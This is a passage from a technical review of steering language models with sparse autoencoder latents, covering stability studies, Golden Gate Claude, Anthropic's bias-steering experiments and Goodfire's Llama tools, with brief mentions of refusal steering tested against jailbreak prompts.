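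The system prompt alone scored best on the benchmarks and did slightly better than the clamps against Crescendo, although it refused far fewer of the unsafe Wild Guard prompts. O'Brien and colleagues also cite earlier work in which steering along a refusal direction, found without an SAE, lowered general performance. In AxBench, too, stronger steering made answers follow instructions less well, whatever the source of the vector. An SAE could still make these side effects worse, but an experiment to show that would have to match steering with and without an SAE on how much they change the target behaviour, then compare their other effects.

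### Small additions in four settings

In a study published in June 2026, Duan looked for side effects inside the model, where they may be visible before they degrade an answer. The interventions were small. Duan added a latent's decoder direction once, at the last token of a 48-token passage, with a multiplier of 1, rather than clamping the latent. The clamps in *Steering LLMs?* started at 100, though in a larger Gemma model.

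Duan sampled 300 latents in each of four settings: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an existing dictionary. The passages for each latent ranged from strongly activating to silent. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens in passage $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average of these changes over $n$ passages. The main measure of stability is

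$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta}) \right|$$

It equals 1 if the addition always moves the scores along the same line. To measure how far the effect spreads, Duan counted the latents in an SAE at a later layer that changed by more than 0.05, and divided the count by the average length of $\Delta_i$ because a direction with a larger effect on the output usually moves more latents.

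The aim was to predict both measures without steering. The predictors included how close a latent's decoder direction is to others in the dictionary, which latents tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction directly affects the next-token scores. On latents left out of the fitting, the predicted and measured rankings correlated at 0.40 to 0.59 for a signed version of stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later latents that moved. Predictors based only on how often or how strongly a latent is active gave lower correlations.

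The best predictor of the spread differed between models. It was crowding among decoder directions in GPT-2 small, the direct effect on next-token scores in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder vector in Gemma. So a researcher can't rely on avoiding latents with close neighbours to get clean steering in every model. The predictions have to be fitted again for each dictionary, which requires steering a sample of its latents first.

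Duan then used the predictions to pick latents that should steer cleanly and others that should not, and tested both groups on new passages. Each cell in the table gives the average for the latents predicted to steer cleanly, followed by the average for the others. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests.

| Setting | Stability (higher is cleaner) | Spread per unit of effect (lower is cleaner) |
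|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

Selection improved both measures only in GPT-2 small, where the reduction in spread is not significant after the strictest correction. The Llama result is better supported because it remains significant after correction and the two groups had effects of almost equal size.

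Stability was low in the two larger models, which matters as much as the differences. Even the latents that Duan expected to steer cleanly scored only about 0.2. If the effects in 256 passages were all equally long and perpendicular to one another, each would still have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 0.06, with their average. The measured effects had more in common than that, but most of an addition's effect on the next-token scores in these models depended on the passage.

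The best explanation for this instability is that later layers respond to the same direction differently in different contexts, so the effect in one context doesn't reliably predict the effect in another. Wrong labels can't explain it, because Duan didn't use labels. The error term can't explain it either, because adding a direction doesn't change that term, and the edits were small.

The measure of spread has two weaknesses. It counts every later latent that changes, including those that produce the concept's proper effect. For example, if raising the San Francisco latent also raises a later latent for California, the measure counts that change even though it isn't a side effect. The measure also depends on the later SAE's encoder, so it would include encoder errors like the one involving latent 2 in the worked example.

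The predictions also might not hold for clamps. In GPT-2 small, when Duan doubled the addition, the advantage in stability persisted but the advantage in spread weakened. A typical clamp makes a much larger change, and the size of that change varies with the latent's activation. When Duan replaced Llama's dictionary with one four times as wide, prediction still worked, but selecting latents in advance gave less consistent benefits.

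### The coffee latent

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Templeton and colleagues' demonstrations with open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They found latents that respond to recognizable topics and steered the model with some of them. But the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and latents for similar topics were hard to tell apart. Because Anthropic's model, Claude, is not public, the comparison assumes that different models learn roughly similar features. A failure in Llama is therefore a reason for caution about the method, but it does not directly refute the results for Claude.

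A wrong label is the simplest explanation for the coffee latent's effect on the word "coffin", since the latent was active on that word even without steering. The error term can't have caused the extra effect, because the edit left it unchanged. The steering strength may have added to the effect, since negative steering can remove more of a direction than the text contained. Ablating the latent on the same sentence would show how much of the effect depends on steering strength.

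The steered model could still call the object a "casket", so the edit seems to have suppressed a word more than an idea. "Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters, and a latent that responds partly to spelling would explain why steering a coffee latent also suppressed "coffin". Absorption might also be involved, as it was for first letters in Gemma, if the coffee latent had taken over part of a more general latent for words beginning with "coff". One test would be to steer the latent on sentences containing "coffer" or "coffers", which share only the spelling, and on sentences about espresso, which share only the topic. If only the first group changed, the label "references to coffee" would be wrong, even though most of the latent's examples mention coffee.

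### Choosing an edit by its effects

If researchers can't predict an edit's effects from a latent's label or activating texts, they can measure the effects and choose the edit accordingly. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) use an SAE to measure how steering vectors change its latents, and choose a vector that raises the target latent with little effect on the others. This vector doesn't have to be one of the SAE's decoder directions. They then judge the result by the model's behaviour and the coherence of its text.

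The two-latent dictionary from the worked example shows how this can help. Adding $d_1$ raises latent 1's reading by 1 but also raises latent 2's by 0.2. A vector $\delta$ that raises only the first has to satisfy

$$w_1 \cdot \delta = 1, \qquad w_2 \cdot \delta = 0$$

which gives $\delta \approx (0.87,\ -0.17,\ 0)$. According to the encoder, this vector has no side effect. But it equals $d_1 - 0.22\, d_2$, so it removes some of the second direction to cancel the encoder's misreading. If later layers detect the second concept in the same way as the encoder, this is the right correction. If they respond to the actual amount of $d_2$, the chosen vector has introduced a side effect that the SAE can't detect.

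Effects on anything the dictionary lacks are invisible in the same way. In this example, a change in the third coordinate would leave both readings unchanged. Measuring the latents at a later layer avoids part of the problem, because the model has processed the edit by then, but that layer's SAE has its own errors and missing directions. A separate check on behaviour is therefore necessary, and it should include tasks unrelated to the target, as in the Phi-3 Mini experiments.

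Duan addresses the same problem by predicting which latents are likely to have wide effects and rejecting them before anyone steers with them. This takes less compute once the predictor exists, but it can only choose among the directions in the dictionary, while a vector chosen by its effects can combine or correct them. No published study compares the two approaches on the same concepts.

Another way to limit side effects is to steer only when necessary. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a classifier to decide which prompts are risky enough to need clamping, which would leave ordinary questions, including the benchmark problems, unaffected. The classifier's mistakes would then matter as much as the latent's, because a harmful prompt that it judged safe would get no extra protection. Clamping would still have the same side effects on the prompts where it is applied.

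How narrow the target is may also matter. Wu and colleagues note one task on which SAEs have beaten other methods, from *Sieve*, a 2024 case study by Karvonen, Pai and colleagues. The goal was to stop a model from using regular expressions, a notation for matching text patterns, when writing code. SAEs gave the best available balance between preventing their use and preserving the model's other abilities. Regular expressions are easy to recognize and have a limited role in a program, whereas refusal is a possible response to any prompt.

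## What AI developers have reported about feature steering

Outsiders cannot steer a model whose weights are secret, so they depend on what its developer reports. In May 2024, Anthropic published demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet in which clamping latents mostly had the effects their labels suggested. In October, it published measurements on the same model, with mixed results.

### Golden Gate Claude

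When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to a model with this latent turned up for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model brought the bridge into most of its answers, relevant or not. Asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) describes asking for names for a pet pelican. The model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it suited the bird's orange colour.

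Anthropic called this edit a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and contrasted it with a system prompt and with further training. The edit is precise in that it moves the activation along one decoder direction, but its effect on behaviour was less precise, since it changed answers about money, love and pelicans. Anthropic did warn users that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

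The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration is good evidence that this decoder direction can make Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues labelled the latent based on the texts that activate it, then clamped it on prompts where it was inactive, so the label could easily have failed to predict what the model would write. Damage to the model is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a large shift in an arbitrary direction probably wouldn't make it mention the same landmark in answer to so many different questions.

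The clamping experiment doesn't show that Sonnet relies on the Golden Gate Bridge latent when it writes about the bridge without clamping. Testing that would require ablating the latent on text about the bridge, where several other latents are also active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents included one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of particular bridges and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent were ablated, these could still supply much of the same information.

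The demonstration also doesn't show that the latent represents only the bridge. The latent is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, so its decoder direction may include something they share with the bridge, which the clamp would have raised as well. We can't tell from the published answers, because Anthropic picked them to illustrate the bridge. Counting how often the model mentioned Alcatraz with and without the clamp would be more informative.

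### Other demonstrations on Sonnet

A less famous demonstration by Templeton and colleagues is a better test of a label. They found a latent that is active on functions that add numbers, and clamped it to five times its maximum while Sonnet processed a function that multiplies. When asked for the function's output on 1 and 2, which is 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This is the specific wrong answer that the label predicts, out of the many that general confusion could have produced.

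In another case, clamping two latents with different labels had much the same effect. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do while the word remains in the conversation, and it replied that it had forgotten. When they clamped a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and said that it couldn't forget. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't identify the concept responsible. Both clamps may have worked through something that the two decoder directions share.

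Clamping a latent sometimes had effects that its label didn't suggest. When a latent for hatred and slurs was clamped to 20 times its maximum activation, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for producing it. Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving and thought it suggested a kind of internal conflict. A simpler possibility is that the latent's direction also includes the condemnation that often accompanies slurs in ordinary text, and the label describes only part of what the clamp added.

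Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with steering vectors made from a handful of examples. They took seven latents that had already steered Sonnet successfully and, for each one, subtracted the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. Two of the resulting vectors worked about as well as the latents, and the other five failed to steer usefully. Because the researchers tested only latents that had already worked, they could not have found a case in which the vector worked and the latent failed. They noted that vectors made from more examples might work as well as latents or better, and left a rigorous comparison to later work.

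Templeton and colleagues raised the concern that a latent's effects might differ from what its activating texts suggest, though they had seen no evidence of this at the time.

### The bias study

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered Sonnet with 29 latents from the dictionary of 34 million. Most concerned social bias, politics or neutrality, but the set also included latents for refusal and for Asian food. The researchers tested each latent at nine strengths, which they call steering factors, between −20 and 20.

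The researchers used five multiple-choice tests. MMLU and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, measured whether the model could still answer knowledge questions correctly. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias, and its score rises when the model's answers follow stereotypes more often. The other two tests covered opinions on abortion and immigration. The researchers estimated each result from ten sampled answers per question and acknowledge that this left visible noise.

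The post describes the edit as adding a constant along the latent's direction, but refers readers to Templeton and colleagues for the details, and their method was clamping. The difference matters at factor 0, where an addition leaves the model alone and a clamp ablates the latent. It doesn't matter when comparing factor −5 with factor 5 on the same text. If $M$ is the latent's maximum and the factors are multiples of it, as in the earlier paper, the two clamped activations differ along the decoder direction by

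$$(5M - f_i) - (-5M - f_i) = 10M$$

and two additions differ by the same amount.

Accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised to find this pattern for all 29 features, and results on PubMedQA were similar. They called the range a "sweet spot" and looked for effects on bias within it.

In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus et al. (2024) report asking Sonnet to complete a sentence about a nurse while they raised a latent labelled "gender bias awareness". At factor 0, the model offered completions with both "he" and "she". At 5, it used "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it rambled about women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse. Schoolteachers also appear in the texts that activate this latent most strongly, so even the incoherent answer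 stayed on the latent's topic.

### Effects on and off target

The table gives the main effects that Anthropic reports between factors −5 and 5.

| Latent | What the researchers measured | Change from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender identity bias | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13 |
| Anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
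| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |
| Left-wing politics | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Left-wing politics | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 |

Anthropic reports these changes as percentages. The changes in answers must be in percentage points, because steering the left-wing latent reduced anti-immigration answers by a reported 25%, from 25 per cent to almost none. The bias figures are probably in percentage points too.

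Both ends of the comparison are steered models, so an increase of 13 between −5 and 5 could come largely from the negative half. In that case, raising the latent from its normal level would change age bias very little. The 29 latents and eleven outcomes also give 319 combinations, and the ones Anthropic describes in the text are among the most striking, so they don't show how a typical latent behaves.

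Raising a latent for awareness of gender bias increased the gender score, though its label might suggest that it would reduce bias. Anthropic suggests that the model overemphasized gender, and points out that automatic labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a latent, not how raising the latent changes the output. The immigration latent may have a similar problem. Its label is about immigrants taking jobs from native workers, so texts that dispute this claim could activate it as well as texts that make it. The claim is also only one part of the argument about immigration, so a small effect on general opinions isn't very surprising.

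The anti-abortion latent is harder to explain, since it moved immigration answers more than five times as far and doesn't appear to be active on texts about immigration. Anthropic thinks the concepts may be correlated inside the model. If Sonnet has learned from its training text that people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration, a clamp that directly changed only the first opinion would also affect the second. The effect on immigration would then come through the intended concept, not from a fault in the clamp.

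The decoder direction could also contain more than opposition to abortion, for example because of absorption. If a specific latent has absorbed a general concept such as conservatism, raising the latent also raises conservatism directly, which makes the intervention fat-handed. The gender latent could likewise have absorbed a general concept of prejudice, which would affect questions about age. Anthropic did not test whether absorption caused any of the off-target effects, and its study doesn't discuss absorption.

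The researchers could distinguish between these explanations with a matched control, steering first with the part of the decoder direction that lies along a probe and then with the remainder. They would have to train the probe on texts in which opposition to abortion and other conservative views vary independently. The error term can't explain the effects, because both kinds of edit leave it unchanged.

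Some of the off-target effects may have occurred because the researchers steered every token, including those in the question. Raising a gender latent may have made Sonnet misread a question about age as one about prejudice in general. The researchers suggest steering only the answer in future. They didn't report results for a random direction of the same length, so it isn't clear how much any shift that large would change these scores.

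Anthropic suggests that a larger SAE might give more precise effects, but Chanin and colleagues found in their spelling experiments that absorption was more common in wider SAEs. If absorption causes the imprecision, adding latents could make it worse.

The researchers conclude more broadly that there is no inherent reason for the texts that activate a latent to match its effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues had earlier found similar evidence. On two prompts, the correlation between how active each latent was and how much ablating it changed the answer was only 0.12. That result concerns the size of a latent's effect, and the bias study shows that its label can also be a poor guide to the kind of effect.

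### The same effects from prompts

Durmus et al. also tried to change the model's opinions with ordinary instructions. They wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and measured the answers on both topics. The next table shows the change in percentage points when an opposed prompt replaces the corresponding supportive one, and the result for the anti-abortion latent.

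| Change | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion latent, −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 |
| Abortion prompt, moderate versions | +70.2 | +35.2 |
| Abortion prompt, strong versions | +55.0 | +7.6 |
| Immigration prompt, moderate versions | +22.3 | +47.6 |
| Immigration prompt, strong versions | +12.3 | +48.8 |

The off-target change was 43 per cent as large as the intended one with the latent, and between 14 and 50 per cent as large with the prompts. The latent was therefore about as selective as a prompt that specifies the model's position on abortion.

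The prompting result is the study's best evidence about the cause of the political off-target effects. Prompting involves no dictionary and no absorbed concept, yet it moved opinions on the other topic by comparable amounts, so the two opinions must be associated in the model. A faulty latent is therefore less necessary to explain the effects, but it is still possible, because a latent could contain a general conservative direction and happen to produce an effect of the same size.

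The prompts also had inconsistent effects. The strong anti-abortion prompt produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the moderate one, 68 per cent against 83. The strong prompt in favour of abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than its moderate version, 41 per cent against 16. Five prompts per topic are too few to show how much of this variation is due to wording. Durmus et al. conclude only that neither method has a clear advantage. They did not compare the two methods for gender and age, so the gender latent's effect on age bias remains unexplained.

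### The neutrality latents

The most encouraging result came from two latents, labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Raising either one within the sweet spot tended to lower all nine BBQ bias scores. Anthropic reports that setting the multiple-perspectives latent to 5 rather than 0 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 per cent, age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent. This latent left accuracy on BBQ unchanged, while the neutrality latent may have reduced it slightly.

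For someone who wants to control a model, lower bias with little loss of performance is a good result whatever the mechanism. It is less clear whether the latents reduce prejudice. BBQ lets the model answer that the text doesn't give enough information, which is the right answer to many of the questions. A latent that makes the model reluctant to commit would lower the bias score even if the model's stereotypes stayed the same. It would also reduce accuracy on questions that the text does answer, which may be what happened with the neutrality latent. Knowing how often the steered model answered that it lacked enough information would help to settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

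The political neutrality latent raises a similar doubt. Steering with it raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 per cent, which Anthropic treats as neutral. A model that picked sides at random would also reach 50 per cent. The stable MMLU scores show that the model still answered factual questions about as accurately as before, but not that its answers on abortion came from weighing both sides.

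### Whether the harmless range is only a weak one

Ronge and colleagues saw a similar range when they steered Llama 3.1 8B, but they object that Anthropic's capability test measures only whether steering does damage. A latent that hardly affects the model would pass easily, so the range between −5 and 5 might be harmless because steering does so little there.

The objection is right about the MMLU curves, but Anthropic also measured effects between −5 and 5, and one latent clearly had an effect there, moving answers about abortion by 50 points. The objection is more convincing for the immigration latent, which moved answers on its own topic by only 3.9 points. The latent's safety in that range is little evidence that anyone could use it to change the model's views on immigration without doing damage. To test this for each latent, researchers would have to report the intended effect and the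 loss of ability at the same steering strength, as O'Brien and colleagues did for refusal.

The range may also be more harmful than the two capability tests suggest, because both were multiple-choice. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped features in Llama, performance fell far more on written mathematics than on MMLU. Anthropic acknowledges that static multiple-choice tests capture only a narrow part of performance, and suggests having people compare the steered model's answers with others across many situations. It also tested only 29 of millions of latents, so it can't say whether the same range would suit the rest.

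A factor of 5 is also a large edit if it means five times the highest activation on the training data. Anthropic worries that steering may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. It proposes three alternatives for later work: multiplying a latent only where it is already active, removing a direction from the activation, and changing one latent only when another is active. The first would be a useful check on the off-target effects, because multiplying the gender latent would have no effect on questions about age where the latent is inactive. If age bias still rose, the latent must have been active on some of those questions.

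### Goodfire's tools for Llama

In September 2024, Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, released a chat interface that let users adjust latents in Llama 3 8B, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire kept the error term and limited each latent to values between minus its maximum and its maximum, a much smaller range than Anthropic used. It chose which latents to offer by using gradients to estimate how much each one affected the model's output. This selection may be why such small changes were enough, whereas Templeton and colleagues usually had to set latents outside their normal range.

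Goodfire found that some latents steered reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It suspects that the model spreads some concepts over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then capture only the part of the concept that earlier layers have written, and later layers would add the rest after the edit. This would be a third way for a clamp to miss part of a concept, besides the error term and absorption. Even a perfect dictionary at layer 19 would miss that part, because it isn't in the activation yet.

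Goodfire also found groups of "echo" latents that respond to much the same inputs. Turning up one of them was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required setting several to negative values. The sparsity penalty allows such duplicates, since two latents with activations of ½ cost the same as one with an activation of 1. Suppose both have the decoder direction $d$. Together they contribute

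$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d = d$$

Raising one of them to 2 gives $2.5\, d$, nearly the same as if the other didn't exist. Ablating one leaves $0.5\, d$, half the original amount.

This explains why ablating one latent may not be enough, but not why setting it to a negative value often wasn't enough either. In the example, setting one latent to −½ would cancel the other completely. Goodfire suggests that later layers may restore what an edit removes, which is known as self-repair. Echoes in real models may also have somewhat different directions, so one can't fully cancel another.

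When Goodfire trained SAEs on a more varied mixture of text, many of the latents were interpretable but seemed less suitable for steering than those from an SAE trained only on conversations. The company guesses that latents become interpretable earlier in training than they become useful for steering. Automatic labelling also did badly on many of the most influential latents, which are often active on punctuation or on the special tokens that structure a chat. The labels tended to describe the token and miss the information the model had stored there. Goodfire proposes labelling latents by what happens when someone raises or ablates them.

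Goodfire says it kept the loss of performance to a minimum, but gives no benchmark scores. A small independent test in January 2025 looked at Auto Steer, a later Goodfire tool that takes a written request such as "be funny" and chooses several latents to change. The test covered ten requests with 30 prompts each, on one small and one large Llama model, and a language model judged the answers. Adding the request to the prompt generally changed the behaviour at least as well as Auto Steer and kept the text coherent, whereas Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Using both together changed the behaviour most, with a similar loss of coherence.

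On the larger model, results improved when a language model, rather than Auto Steer, picked three latents from a list of ten. Part of the weakness therefore came from how Auto Steer chose latents and their values. Because both methods changed several latents at once, the test doesn't measure how well any single latent worked. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated the demonstration and the programming interface to its SAEs.
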